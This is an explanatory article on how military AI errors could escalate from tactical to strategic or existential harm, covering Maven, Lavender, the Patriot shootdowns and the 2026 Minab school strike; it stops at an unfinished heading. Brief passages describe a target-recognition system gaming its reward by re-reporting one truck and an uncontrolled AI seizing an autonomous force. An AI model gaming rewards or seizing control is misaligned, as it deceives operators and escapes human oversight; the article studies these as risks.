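# Tactical, strategic and existential risks of AI in warfare, and how one can lead to another

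## Military AI, levels of war and the meaning of escalation

Military artificial intelligence is the use of AI by armed forces. It ranges from software that schedules spare parts to drones that find and attack targets on their own. Its dangers also vary widely in scale. A faulty target list can kill the wrong people in one strike. A false alarm can push two governments towards a war that neither wanted. A nuclear war, or an AI system that people can no longer control, could in the worst case do harm from which humanity would not recover.

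One way to order these dangers is by how far the harm spreads. A tactical risk is one whose direct harm stays within an engagement or campaign. A strategic risk affects whether a state starts a war, widens it or uses nuclear weapons. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse in humanity's prospects. This scale is a working tool, not an official standard. It is mainly useful for asking how harm at one tier could lead to harm at a higher one. An escalation pathway is the sequence of events and decisions that connects the two.

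### What armed forces use AI for

The term "military AI" covers systems too varied for most arguments to apply to all of them. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) surveys systems from drone swarms to paperwork tools and shows that an objection to one type often does not apply to another. Five types are relevant to escalation.

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. It need not contain any AI, and a remotely piloted drone is not autonomous if its pilot makes every targeting decision. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) makes both points. It adds, more importantly for escalation, that the person who activates such a weapon may not know precisely what it will strike, or when and where.

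A decision-support system gives people assessments, target lists or courses of action but does not itself use force. Wood and colleagues place these systems in the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), the American colonel John Boyd's model of decision-making. The software helps with the first three steps, and a person or another system carries out the fourth. The best-known example is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds for the Pentagon. According to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*, Maven takes in data from more than 150 sources, including satellites, drones and radar. Image-recognition software then draws yellow boxes around possible targets and blue outlines around friendly forces and no-strike zones, and another module recommends a weapon for each target. A commander who accepts Maven's target list lets the software determine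 much of what the weapons will hit, even though Maven does not fire them.

Early-warning systems use sensors and software to alert a government to incoming missiles. Nuclear forces have used computers for some of their work since the 1960s. Machine learning could in principle recognise a launch sooner, but it needs examples to learn from, and hardly any exist. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, points out that developers would have to train the software on simulated attacks. Although early-warning software is not a weapon, an error in it can reach a head of government within minutes.

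Logistics and planning are among the oldest military uses of AI. *Code, Command, and Conflict* (Mishra, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) traces them to the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool, which the United States developed in the late 1980s to work out how best to move people and supplies. Newer tools forecast when equipment will need maintenance and generate scenarios for wargames. Errors in this work mostly waste time and money, although a tool that drafts plans for a whole campaign is close to decision support.

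Cyber agents are programs that carry out operations on computer networks, in attack or defence, through many steps and with little human direction. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, is the main American policy on autonomy in weapons. It covers non-lethal and non-kinetic force as well as bombs and bullets, but it expressly excludes cyberspace capabilities, so its requirements on human judgment do not apply to cyber agents.

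### Degrees of human control

Writers on the subject describe human control by a person's position relative to the "loop" of finding, choosing and attacking a target.

With a human in the loop, a person approves each action. Altius drones, made by the American company Anduril, can recognise and track targets by themselves, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must still decide whether to engage or abort, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. With a human on the loop, the machine proceeds unless a person vetoes it. An obvious use is defending a crewed ship against a volley of missiles, where approving each action would take too long. With a human out of the loop, nobody intervenes after launch. Israel's Harpy drone, which dates from the early 1990s, detects enemy radar emitters and destroys them on its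 own.

The official American terms do not quite match this division. Under the Pentagon's directive, a weapon whose operator has only a veto still counts as autonomous, because it can select and attack targets without further input. A "semi-autonomous" weapon does not need the operator's approval for each shot. The operator may choose a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks, and leave the weapon to attack its members, but may not choose a general class of target, such as every tank of one model. Just Security describes a case in which a brigade launches a drone swarm at a tank formation that scouts saw twenty minutes earlier, and the tanks scatter before the swarm arrives. The directive's wording leaves unclear whether the drones may then find and attack the tanks one by one.

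The degree of human control depends on policy as much as on engineering. Altius could plausibly run a whole mission alone, but its users reportedly choose not to let it. It can also be hard to establish afterwards how much control a human had, as with the Turkish Kargu-2 drone. In Libya, the drone reportedly attacked convoys and retreating fighters without a data link to an operator, and some analysts concluded that it had acted as a fully autonomous weapon. Its manufacturer, STM, disputes this and says that a human operator conducts its precision strikes.

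A person may also approve a machine's output without exercising judgment. Automation bias is the tendency to accept such output without enough checking. It does little harm when a calculator splits a restaurant bill, but it could do great harm when an algorithm identifies missile launches. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* links the bias to the life cycle of a technology. Early on, users tend to overestimate a system and stop looking for its errors. Later, they can come to distrust a system that has become more reliable than they believe.

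Soviet Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov is the standard example of an officer who distrusted an automated warning. In 1983 the Soviet warning system Oko showed an incoming American nuclear attack, and Petrov correctly reported a malfunction to his superiors. Oko did not use machine learning. The worry about a modern successor is that the officer on duty might trust it more than Petrov trusted Oko, or that no officer might be on duty at all.

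### The levels of war

Military doctrine divides war into three levels. The tactical level covers battles and engagements. The strategic level covers national aims and the use of armed force to reach them. The operational level covers campaigns, which connect the other two. *Distinctions Between the Levels of War*, a US Army training text, treats the levels as a spectrum with no precise boundaries.

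The operational level of war is a fairly recent addition in the United States. *Levels of Failure* (LeFever, 2020), written by a major at the Marine Corps staff college, dates it to the Army's 1982 field manual, whose writers wanted to link tactical actions to military strategic objectives. The paper argues that the armed forces have since stretched the model to explain how tactics serve national policy, which it does badly. A later Army manual, *FM 3-0*, has a more useful rule for thinking about risk. It classifies an action by its effect on objectives, regardless of the type of unit or equipment, so killing a head of state with one small drone would be a strategic action.

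The three tiers of risk, like the levels of war, are defined by effects. The levels help staffs divide up planning and command, while the tiers describe how far harm spreads. The operational level adds little to that description, so its risks are assigned to the tactical or strategic tier. If a supply algorithm sends fuel to the wrong port and an offensive stalls, the risk is tactical because the damage stays within the campaign. If a planning tool recommends an advance so close to a rival's capital that the rival prepares its nuclear weapons, the risk is strategic because the danger is now a wider war. The drawback is that one mistaken strike and one ruined campaign fall into the same tier, even if the campaign kills a thousand times as many people. The existential tier has no counterpart in the doctrine.

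### Escalation and stability

Escalation means crossing a threshold that makes a conflict more intense or wider. The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS) distinguishes vertical escalation, in which the fighting intensifies (for example, through heavier bombing), from horizontal escalation, in which it spreads to new places, times or domains (for example, through the opening of a second front). HCSS also observes that escalation tends to reinforce itself, whatever started it, because not losing becomes a goal in its own right.

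RAND's *Dangerous Thresholds* (2008), a study of how to manage escalation, uses the usual division of escalation by cause. It draws on cases from the First World War to Somalia. According to the summary in the Small Wars Journal, leaders need to understand and dampen three mechanisms: deliberate, accidental and inadvertent escalation.

- Deliberate escalation is a step that a government takes knowing that it raises the stakes. A state that is losing a border war bombs its enemy's oil ports to force a settlement.
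- Accidental escalation follows from an event that nobody ordered, such as a malfunction. A drone loses its navigation signal, crosses a frontier and destroys a barracks, and the neighbouring state shoots back.
- Inadvertent escalation follows from a deliberate act whose effect on the opponent was not foreseen. A navy lays sensors across a strait to protect its convoys from submarines. Some of those submarines carry the opponent's nuclear missiles, and the opponent takes the sensors for preparations to destroy them.

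Autonomous weapons make accidental and inadvertent escalation harder to tell apart, because a commander can order a launch without having a particular target in mind. A workable test is whether the weapon hit what the commander meant it to hit. If it did not, the resulting escalation is accidental. If it did, but the opponent attached more significance to the attack than the commander expected, the escalation is inadvertent.

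Neither kind of mishap has often led to war. In an October 2024 commentary, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS (2024)) accepts that incidents can escalate a crisis but says that few wars have begun without policymakers' authorisation. It calls such wars "inadvertent", a term that here includes accidental wars. This record gives a reason to expect that most battlefield errors will stop well short of war between states. It is weaker evidence about forces that act faster than policymakers can meet, because there has been little fighting of that kind.

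Strategic stability is a condition in which no state feels pressure to strike first, even in a crisis. It depends heavily on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after suffering a nuclear attack. A state confident that it could retaliate can wait, so sensors that seem to threaten its missile submarines alarm it much more than losing a few ordinary ships would.

### What is in service in late 2026

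AI decision support is in heavy use. In March 2026 the Pentagon's deputy head, Steve Feinberg, ordered that Palantir's Maven system become a program of record by the end of September, which would give it stable long-term funding. Maven was already the US military's primary AI operating system, and American forces had carried out thousands of strikes on Iran in three weeks, according to the Reuters report in Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026). Palantir maintains that its software makes no lethal decisions and that people select and approve the targets.

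At a Palantir event that month, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, head of the agency that then oversaw Maven, said the system could produce 1,000 target recommendations an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds. Tom's Hardware also reports a claim that about 20 people using Maven matched the targeting output of a 2,000-person cell from the Iraq war. Figures from a vendor's event call for some caution, but if these are roughly right, the smaller staff also leaves fewer people to check each target before approving it.

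The number of Maven users has grown quickly. Tom's Hardware reported more than 20,000 active users in the spring, and *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reported more than 100,000 in September, though the earlier figure may come from a stricter count. *Pentagon AI User Base Hits 1.5M as Battlefield Integration Accelerates* (Smith, 2026) reports 1.5 million users of all AI tools across the department, up from 80,000 a year earlier, but this total is little evidence of how much AI is used in combat. AI for logistics is also in service, increasingly on the same platform. ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* lists supply chains, force readiness and budget data among Maven's newer uses.

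AI has been adopted more slowly in nuclear operations. The analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Depp told War on the Rocks in 2026 that nuclear uses were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis and office work. They named cybersecurity for nuclear command networks as one area where work continues. In November 2024 China and the United States publicly agreed that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons. Of the five uses, offensive cyber agents are the hardest to put a date on, because armed forces have strong reasons to keep them secret.

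Some autonomous weapons are in service. The Harpy has existed for three decades, and Ukrainian intelligence, whose country is at war with Russia, says that Russia has used the V2U drone since February 2025. The V2U reportedly finds, selects and attacks targets without an operator. Just Security found no reports that the United States has fielded offensive fully autonomous weapons, and reads current US policy as not authorising them, but it also found no direct official denial. The 2023 US directive requires senior officials to approve most such weapons before development and again before fielding, but contains no general ban.

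American plans point towards less human control. The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, the new text says that humans currently initiate actions, but it envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A White House memorandum in mid-2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update Directive 3000.09, but no new version seems to have become public by early December.

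A planned Autonomous Warfare Command would bring the services' separate drone efforts under one four-star headquarters. It is due to reach initial capability by October 1, 2027, according to a memo obtained by Vincent (2026) in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, but National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* says it "remains a concept". The Army wants to speed up fielding of autonomous artillery, combat vehicles and reconnaissance systems by fiscal year 2028.

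In November 2026, the member states of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty on especially harmful arms, gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reports that the states had not decided whether it should be legally binding. Existing humanitarian law applies to these weapons in the meantime.

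## Choosing a scale and placing a risk on it

One way to divide up the risks of military AI is by type of weapon. The experts who are to draft an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons, for example, will deal with one type. Published work also sorts the risks by the kind of concern they raise, by cause and consequence, by the damage to a country's position, and by the size and persistence of the harm. Each method suits a different purpose, but none lets an analyst quickly judge how far a battlefield error could escalate.

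### Published schemes and their uses

A weapon's type is usually easier to establish than its effects, so sorting by type appeals to people who write rules. Wood and colleagues put military AI into four groups: decision support, weapons, support for operations, and administrative work. The grouping suits people who buy and test equipment, because a drone that steers itself to a target needs different tests from a program that summarises intelligence reports. But a system's group is a poor guide to the scale of its risk. Wood and colleagues concede that a system by itself rarely shows whether its use is permissible, and that the context and the limits on its use usually matter far more, but they leave context out for reasons of length. Ranking dangers depends mostly on context, because the same drone is a minor hazard over a desert training range and a serious one beside a rival's missile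 base.

RAND published a taxonomy in 2020 that sorts the risks by the kind of concern. *AI and International Security*, Puscas's report for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), lists its classes as ethical and legal, operational, and strategic. According to Arda's *Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024), ethical risks concern law, moral responsibility and privacy; operational risks concern how the AI functions; and strategic risks concern the spread of AI and its effects on the international order. The taxonomy is useful for dividing work among lawyers, engineers and strategists, but less useful for following a chain of events, because one incident can belong to all three classes. If hackers send an armed drone across a border and it kills civilians there, the incident raises legal and technical questions and could lead to war.

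Puscas's taxonomy comes close to separating causes from consequences. The first group covers risks of the technology: unintended failures, deliberate attacks on a system, and the mistakes people make when they trust a system too much or too little. The second covers risks to global security: miscalculation (a wrong decision about force caused by bad intelligence or a bad forecast), escalation, and proliferation (the spread of weapons or of AI itself to new users).

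One of Puscas's examples shows how a system can fail without an attacker. If designers reward a target-recognition system for every military truck it detects, it may learn to circle one small area and report the same truck again and again, collecting a reward each time. If a headquarters then took the reports for a build-up of enemy forces, the technical failure would have become a miscalculation, and a strike on the supposed build-up could turn it into an escalation. Puscas stresses that one risk can lead to another in this way, and her scheme is probably the best of those compared here for finding where a pathway begins. She wrote it to prepare for talks on confidence-building measures, which are steps such as notification or hotlines that make rivals less likely to misread each other. The scheme does not grade harm by size, so a miscalculation could mean the loss of a platoon or of a city.

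*Strategic competition in the age of AI* (Black, Eken and colleagues, 2024), a study commissioned by the UK's defence and foreign ministries, comes closer to a scale. It was written partly because much earlier research had dealt with the tactical level or with non-military subjects such as AI safety. It uses three grades of impact. An issue is "significant" if it could put a country at a disadvantage in hostile competition short of war, "severe" if it could do so in a conventional war, and "catastrophic" if it could bring about a catastrophe or an existential threat. Black and colleagues used published research and interviews with 54 officials and experts to pick ten priority issues, including deepfakes that mislead commanders in a crisis, biological weapons in the hands of non-state groups, and artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI that could match people across a wide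 range of tasks.

These grades help a government decide which problems deserve its attention first. They work less well for single events. A mistaken strike that kills hundreds of foreign civilians might not disadvantage the attacker at all, so it would have no clear grade. The top grade also covers both catastrophes that humanity would survive and those it would not.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), which the Future of Life Institute funded, describes harm along three dimensions instead of sorting it into classes. Magnitude runs from a local disruption to large-scale loss of life. A mistaken strike and a ruined campaign are both tactical, but they differ in magnitude. Temporal profile is whether the effects are immediate and brief or delayed and lasting. Systemic depth is how far the harm reaches into political, economic and social life, and how hard it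 is to repair.

However, the Federation doesn't set cut-off points or weights for the dimensions. An attack that kills a thousand people in a day scores high on magnitude, while a disinformation campaign that weakens trust in elections for a decade scores high on duration and depth. Which is worse depends on the weight given to each dimension, and reasonable people will disagree about the weights. The dimensions are therefore more useful for describing harms within a tier than for ranking risks across tiers.

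### The nearest match to the three tiers

None of these schemes uses exactly the tiers tactical, strategic and existential. Neither does any of the nine earlier taxonomies in Arda's review, which ranges from the harms of language models to the sources of human extinction. Someone may have published such a scheme elsewhere, but it does not seem to be in common use. Black and colleagues come nearest, with three ordered grades, the highest of which includes existential threats. Their lower grades differ from the other two tiers, because "significant" covers hostile acts short of war and "severe" covers being at a disadvantage in a war, whereas a strategic risk affects whether a war starts or grows. Puscas mentions the option of sorting risks by the tactical or operational level of targeting, but she chooses another structure.

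The gap probably exists because different researchers study different tiers. RAND's taxonomy covers systems that armed forces could plausibly field within 10 to 15 years, and it leaves out extinction caused by a superintelligent machine. Arda considers taxonomies of existential risk necessary but concentrates on immediate political risks. But according to *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk* (Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke, 2023), researchers on global catastrophe have usually studied future, more general AI from outside the defence sector and paid relatively little attention to how armed forces might use AI in the near term.

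The same word can mean different things in different schemes. RAND defines a strategic risk as one that seriously challenges a country's national objectives, and Puscas notes that RAND judged the risks from the American perspective. The spread of cheap armed drones to terrorist groups is a strategic risk by that definition. It has no tier of its own on the three-tier scale, because it is a trend. One can instead classify an event that the trend makes more likely, such as a terrorist drone attack that leads the victim's government to invade the country where the group is based.

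### Three questions, in order

An analyst can place an event on the scale by asking three questions:

1. Does the direct harm stay within an engagement or campaign?
2. Does the event change a state's reasons to start a war, widen it or use nuclear weapons?
3. Could the result be beyond recovery?

Direct harm is the harm an event does before anyone decides how to respond. It includes deaths from a misdirected bomb but not deaths from the retaliation. If the direct harm stays within the fighting already under way, the event's direct tier is tactical, however many people die. A strike on a town in a neighbouring country that is not at war falls outside that fighting, so the analyst moves on to the question about reasons for war. The analyst does the same for an event that does no direct harm, such as a false missile warning, which first changes what a government believes it must do.

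The question about reasons for war has to be answered from each government's point of view. SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm peace research institute, defines nuclear escalation as a conventional conflict growing past what one or more parties perceive as a critical threshold and ending in the use of nuclear weapons. One party's perception is enough for the threshold to be crossed. If an attacker thinks it has destroyed an ordinary air-defence radar, but the defender believes it has lost part of its warning against nuclear attack, the defender's belief makes the answer yes.

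Changing a state's reasons takes less than causing a war, since a government may gain a new reason to fight and still decide against it. An event's effect depends on what the situation would have been without it, so timing matters. If two states have shelled each other's cities for a year, one more mistaken strike on a city gives them little new reason to escalate. The same strike in the first hour of a border stand-off could change both governments' plans.

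The question about recovery concerns humanity as a whole, so it is stricter than the ordinary sense of "irreversible". The Federation of American Scientists treats air strikes, troop movements and public accusations as irreversible because a government cannot easily take them back, but most such acts do not affect humanity's long-term prospects.

The death toll alone does not determine whether a risk is strategic or existential. Maas and colleagues define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least one million people, within minutes to several years, across at least several regions of the world. They chose a figure between two used by the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, who wrote that 10,000 deaths might be too few to qualify and 10 million would be enough. One million people is about one in 8,000 of those now alive. A war could kill more than that and still reach only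 the strategic tier, if the survivors were able to rebuild. An existential outcome need not begin with mass death, because a regime that nobody could ever remove might destroy humanity's prospects while most people lived on.

### Why the event matters more than the weapon

The questions apply to events because one weapon can be involved in events of every tier. If an autonomous drone destroys an enemy truck, the harm is tactical. If the same drone destroys a missile launcher that the enemy keeps for nuclear retaliation, the enemy has a reason to use its other launchers before it loses them too. Different machines can also produce the same kind of event. The Soviet false alarm of 1983 was as dangerous as one from a machine-learning system would be.

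Sorting risks by weapon can also make it easy to overlook what happens after the first harm. Maas and colleagues judge it unlikely that autonomous weapons could themselves cause a global catastrophe in the near term, given what such weapons cost and how many manufacturers can produce. They see much more potential for catastrophe in the interaction between AI and nuclear weapons. Their judgment is sensible as an estimate of how many people autonomous weapons could kill directly, but it does not rule out that a handful of them, used in the wrong place, could start a larger war.

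For that reason, each risk needs two entries, one for the tier of its direct harm and one for the highest tier it could reach. A scenario from Puscas shows why. A reconnaissance drone watches a contested border, using navigation software trained on real and simulated flights to supplement GPS in case the enemy jams the signal. The software fails over a cluttered landscape of mountains, lakes and villages, and the drone flies into the neighbouring country's airspace at a time of high tension. The neighbour may take this for a provocation or an attack and immediately respond with force.

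The label "tactical, could reach strategic" fits this flight because the direct harm is at most the loss of a drone, but the event could escalate. "Tactical" alone is correct but omits the possible escalation, and "strategic" alone would suggest that the flight was as alarming from the outset as a false missile warning. The two parts of the label are also uncertain for different reasons. The direct harm depends mainly on the machine and its surroundings, while the highest tier the event could reach depends on how people interpret it and what they do next.

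The highest tier needs a limit because, with enough bad luck, any event could end in nuclear war, and a label that fits every risk is useless. A reasonable limit is to count only chains of events in which the analyst can say who would act at each step and what reason that actor would consider sufficient. Chains that need a second, unrelated accident do not count. Under this rule, the stray drone incident goes no higher than the strategic tier. Even if both neighbours had nuclear weapons, each further step would require a government to prefer a bigger war to an apology for a lost drone. A drone that flew over a nuclear base just as the base was preparing for an attack would be a different event and would need its own label.

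### Six cases

The table applies the test to six events.

| Event | Direct tier | Highest tier | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| An air-defence system shoots down a friendly aircraft | Tactical | Tactical | The crew's own side or its ally fired the missile, so neither has a reason to start or widen a war |
| Targeting software puts the wrong building on a target list | Tactical | Strategic | The deaths occur within the campaign, but the building may belong to a state that then joins the war |
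| Sensors and software track a state's missile submarines | Strategic | Existential | The state may fear losing its ability to retaliate and fire first |
| Warning software reports missiles that do not exist | Strategic | Existential | A government may launch its own missiles in reply |
| A state announces that a machine will retaliate with nuclear weapons | Strategic | Existential | Rivals must plan around the threat, and a fault could carry it out without a human decision |
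| An intruder takes control of a whole autonomous force | Strategic | Existential | The state loses its defences at once, and the intruder might keep power permanently |

The friendly aircraft example is a useful check on the method because it shows that a deadly failure of an automated weapon can stay at the bottom of the scale. Such a failure may still do serious political damage. An ally might withdraw its forces from the coalition, but that would make the war smaller.

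The faulty target list is harder to place because the highest tier depends on where the campaign is fought. The strategic entry might be too high for a civil war far from any major power's interests, and too low for a war against a nuclear-armed state, where the list might include a command post that also controls nuclear missiles. An analyst who knows the campaign should write a label for it rather than rely on the general one.

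In the submarine case, both states can gain a reason to fire first. The state that owns the submarines gains one only if it learns or suspects that someone is following them. The state tracking them can gain one even if it keeps the tracking secret, because it may come to believe that it could destroy the submarines before they launched.

The label for the captured force depends little on whether the intruder is a foreign intelligence service, a group of officers or an AI system that people no longer control. The Federation of American Scientists notes that security analysis normally separates the threat (a hostile state, say) from the vulnerability (a weak password), and that autonomous AI could blur this distinction because poor training and oversight might themselves create the hostile actor. Classifying risks by event puts all three cases in one row, whereas a scheme based on actors would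 have to separate them from the start. The analyst can note afterwards which intruders could hold on to power.

Three of the four existential entries (the submarine, false-warning and automated-threat cases) depend on the contested assumption that humanity might never recover from a large nuclear war. Someone who believes humanity would recover from even the worst nuclear war would rate all three as strategic. The captured-force case would remain existential, because the intruder could do permanent harm without a nuclear war.

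### Common errors

The tiers measure only how much harm an event would do, though many people read a high tier as a prediction. In ordinary risk management, "risk" covers both likelihood and harm; Puscas cites a definition of this kind from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Black and colleagues thought the uncertainty too great to attach a likelihood to each issue, so they use "catastrophic" to mean that an issue could lead to catastrophe, however likely that is.

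An analyst may also make the opposite mistake and move a false missile warning down the scale because such warnings so rarely lead to anything. The alarm that Petrov dismissed killed nobody, but it still belongs in the strategic tier, with existential as its highest tier, because the label describes what could have followed. The low chance of disaster belongs in a separate column. A tactical risk may deserve more attention than an existential one if it occurs every week and is easy to fix. The Federation of American Scientists adds that targeting errors with little immediate effect can accumulate and wear down operators' trust in their systems.

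Another error is to count one chain of events in three tiers. Suppose a faulty target list leads to a strike on a third country's compound, that country enters the war, and the war eventually goes nuclear. A risk register (an organisation's list of its risks) might have one row for misidentification, another for escalation and a third for nuclear war. It would then seem to contain three dangers instead of one, and the deaths in the nuclear war might be counted three times. This is an easy mistake to make with taxonomies whose classes overlap. Arda, for example, describes his twelve political risks as reinforcing one another and not mutually exclusive, which is fine for a survey but means they should not be added up. The remedy is to give each starting event one row, with two entries. A false missile warning that could lead to the same nuclear war has its own row, because correcting the target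 list would not prevent the false warning.

Finally, the use of AI near nuclear weapons is weak evidence that a risk belongs in a high tier, though some people treat any such use as existential. A nuclear force needs spare parts, translations and duty rosters like any other. If scheduling software delays a repair and one submarine leaves port a week late, a state with several others at sea has no new reason to strike. The delay would matter if the state had only one submarine ready to sail and a rival knew it. An Atlantic Council report argues that offensive use of AI does not by itself raise or lower the nuclear threshold, and *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* gives arguments for and against the view that AI threatens stability at all. A risk is more likely to belong in a high tier if the software's output could make someone believe that an attack is under way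 or that a retaliatory force is about to be lost. Software for purely conventional operations can also create that belief if it recommends a strike on a command post from which the enemy also controls its nuclear weapons.

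## Tactical risks: errors in the use of force on the battlefield

An engagement runs from a sensor that detects something to a weapon that hits it, and an error at any step can kill the wrong people. Suppose a drone films a lorry beside a warehouse. Recognition software labels the lorry a missile launcher, and a database lists the warehouse as an ammunition depot. A decision-support system combines the two, ranks the site above forty others and recommends bombing it. An officer approves the strike, and an aircraft carries it out. If the lorry was carrying timber, the fault may lie with the software, an outdated database record or the officer, who approved the strike without watching the film.

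### From sensor to strike

Recognition software learns from example images, and its test scores indicate how accurate it will be only on scenes that resemble those examples. If most of the examples show launchers in a desert, the software may mislabel a timber lorry in snow and still give the label a high confidence score. Engineers call this distribution shift. The problem is worse for armies than for most users because they can't photograph the next battlefield in advance.

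Enemies and civilians can also cause the error on purpose, with decoys or camouflage. In the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, people have hung plastic sheets at an angle over gas tanks so that the cameras on Russian drones will not recognise the shape, according to *AI sama izbrala tarčo, trije mrtvi*, a Slovenian news report. Decoys fool human pilots too, but a trick that works on one copy of a program will probably work on every other copy.

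A target database can be wrong even if the recognition software works perfectly. For example, a warehouse may have been a depot when an analyst entered it and have since become a clinic. Combining sources helps only if they are independent. If five sources copied the same old entry, the system may present the building as a depot with unusually strong confirmation.

How software ranks targets depends on what its designers chose to measure. If they score targets by military value and by how quickly a weapon can reach them, but leave out nearby civilians, the software may rank a launcher in a crowded street above one in an empty field. The designers are at fault in that case, because the software is working as designed.

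Finally, the officer may approve without checking. The psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured automation bias in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), using a simulated flight task. Some student volunteers had an automated aid that usually flagged important events, while others watched the instruments unaided. When the aid failed to flag an event, the students who had it missed the event about 41% of the time, compared with 3% for the unaided students.

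*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) describes a larger experiment, in which 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft as friendly or hostile with advice from a person or an AI. People who knew least about AI tended to distrust it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this overreliance levelled off among the most knowledgeable. Neither experiment tested officers in combat, but the second suggests that a short training course could make overreliance worse. The Federation of American Scientists recommends independent review, logs that can be audited later, and tests of how people actually use military decision support.

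### Older automation: the Patriot shootdowns

Such errors did not begin with machine learning. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. The Patriot then classified radar tracks using hand-written rules based on features such as speed and flight path.

The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait. According to the British military inquiry, the Patriot classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, because the criteria for that class were too broad. The aircraft's friend-or-foe transponder had probably failed. The crew of the battery had no direct link to headquarters because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired.

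Ten days later a Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18. Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018) describes how the system displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer ordered the launchers to "ready", which was not an order to fire. But the system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready.

The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, later pointed out that Patriot crews had learned to trust the software, which made sense against a heavy missile attack. But Iraq's attack was light. When real targets are rare, false alarms can make up a large share of engagements even if the false-alarm rate is very low. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and Patriots mistakenly shot down two aircraft, or about one per 20,000 sorties. Because Patriots engaged only nine Iraqi missiles, those two aircraft made up 18% of their 11 engagements.

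### Target lists in Gaza

*'Lavender'* (2024), Yuval Abraham's investigation for +972 Magazine, describes an Israeli program of the same name, drawing on interviews with six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. They said the program scored residents of Gaza on how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and that early in the war it marked as many as 37,000 people. The army checked a sample of several hundred, found the label correct in about 90% of cases and approved the program for wide use. Some officers then spent about 20 seconds on each name, mostly to confirm that the target was a man.

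If the 90% figure held across the whole list, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 people. This is an estimate of false labels, not deaths, because the army did not attack everyone on the list. The officers also said commanders accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on one junior militant. Humans set that limit, and a perfectly accurate classifier would not have prevented those deaths.

The Israeli army denies using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It calls Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence and says analysts must examine each target independently. Both sides accept that Lavender exists, but they disagree about whether its output served as a target list and how carefully people checked it. Outsiders can't settle that without the army's own records.

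### Targeting in the 2026 war with Iran

The US campaign against Iran used AI on a larger scale. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites senior officials who said Maven helped identify top-priority targets and choose weapons. American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. Rudaw, citing the Washington Post, reports that Maven processed fewer than 100 targets a day before AI was added and 5,000 a day once it included language models. However, Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) cautioned in March that the exact extent of AI's use in Iran was unclear.

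On February 28, the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in the southern city of Minab. Reported death tolls range from more than 150, including at least 123 children, to more than 170. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported in October that officials intended to withhold the Pentagon's inquiry until after the US elections. Most of what is known about the inquiry's findings comes from officials who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg.

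The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* gives the most detailed account, which begins years before the war. The school building was once part of a compound belonging to the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Walls separated it from the compound by about 2017, and images from 2018 show a football field and children's markings on the ground. An American analyst noted changes in 2019, but in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, which continued to list the site as military. Staff reviewed the building again in later years but did not correct the entry.

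The opening assault then brought pressure, as American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that Maven helped staff finish in minutes much of the target-list work that used to take hours. Some staff at US Central Command, which ran the campaign, expected Maven to catch outdated intelligence. The Pentagon had cut the teams that look for civilians near targets, and none of their members reviewed the site.

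Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. No evidence has emerged that Maven malfunctioned or chose the school by itself. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that a UN-backed mission nevertheless found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. The White House dismissed the UN Human Rights Council, to which the mission reports, saying it had achieved nothing for human rights.

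This evidence suggests that the strike on the school resulted from an outdated record and a missing check, both of which could have occurred in a war without AI. GZERO Media's *How AI is being used in the Iran war* observes that people now tend to blame AI even when nobody has shown that it played a part. But Maven probably contributed by making the pace possible and by giving busy staff a reason to think that something else was doing the checking.

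### The Russian drone in Zaporizhzhia

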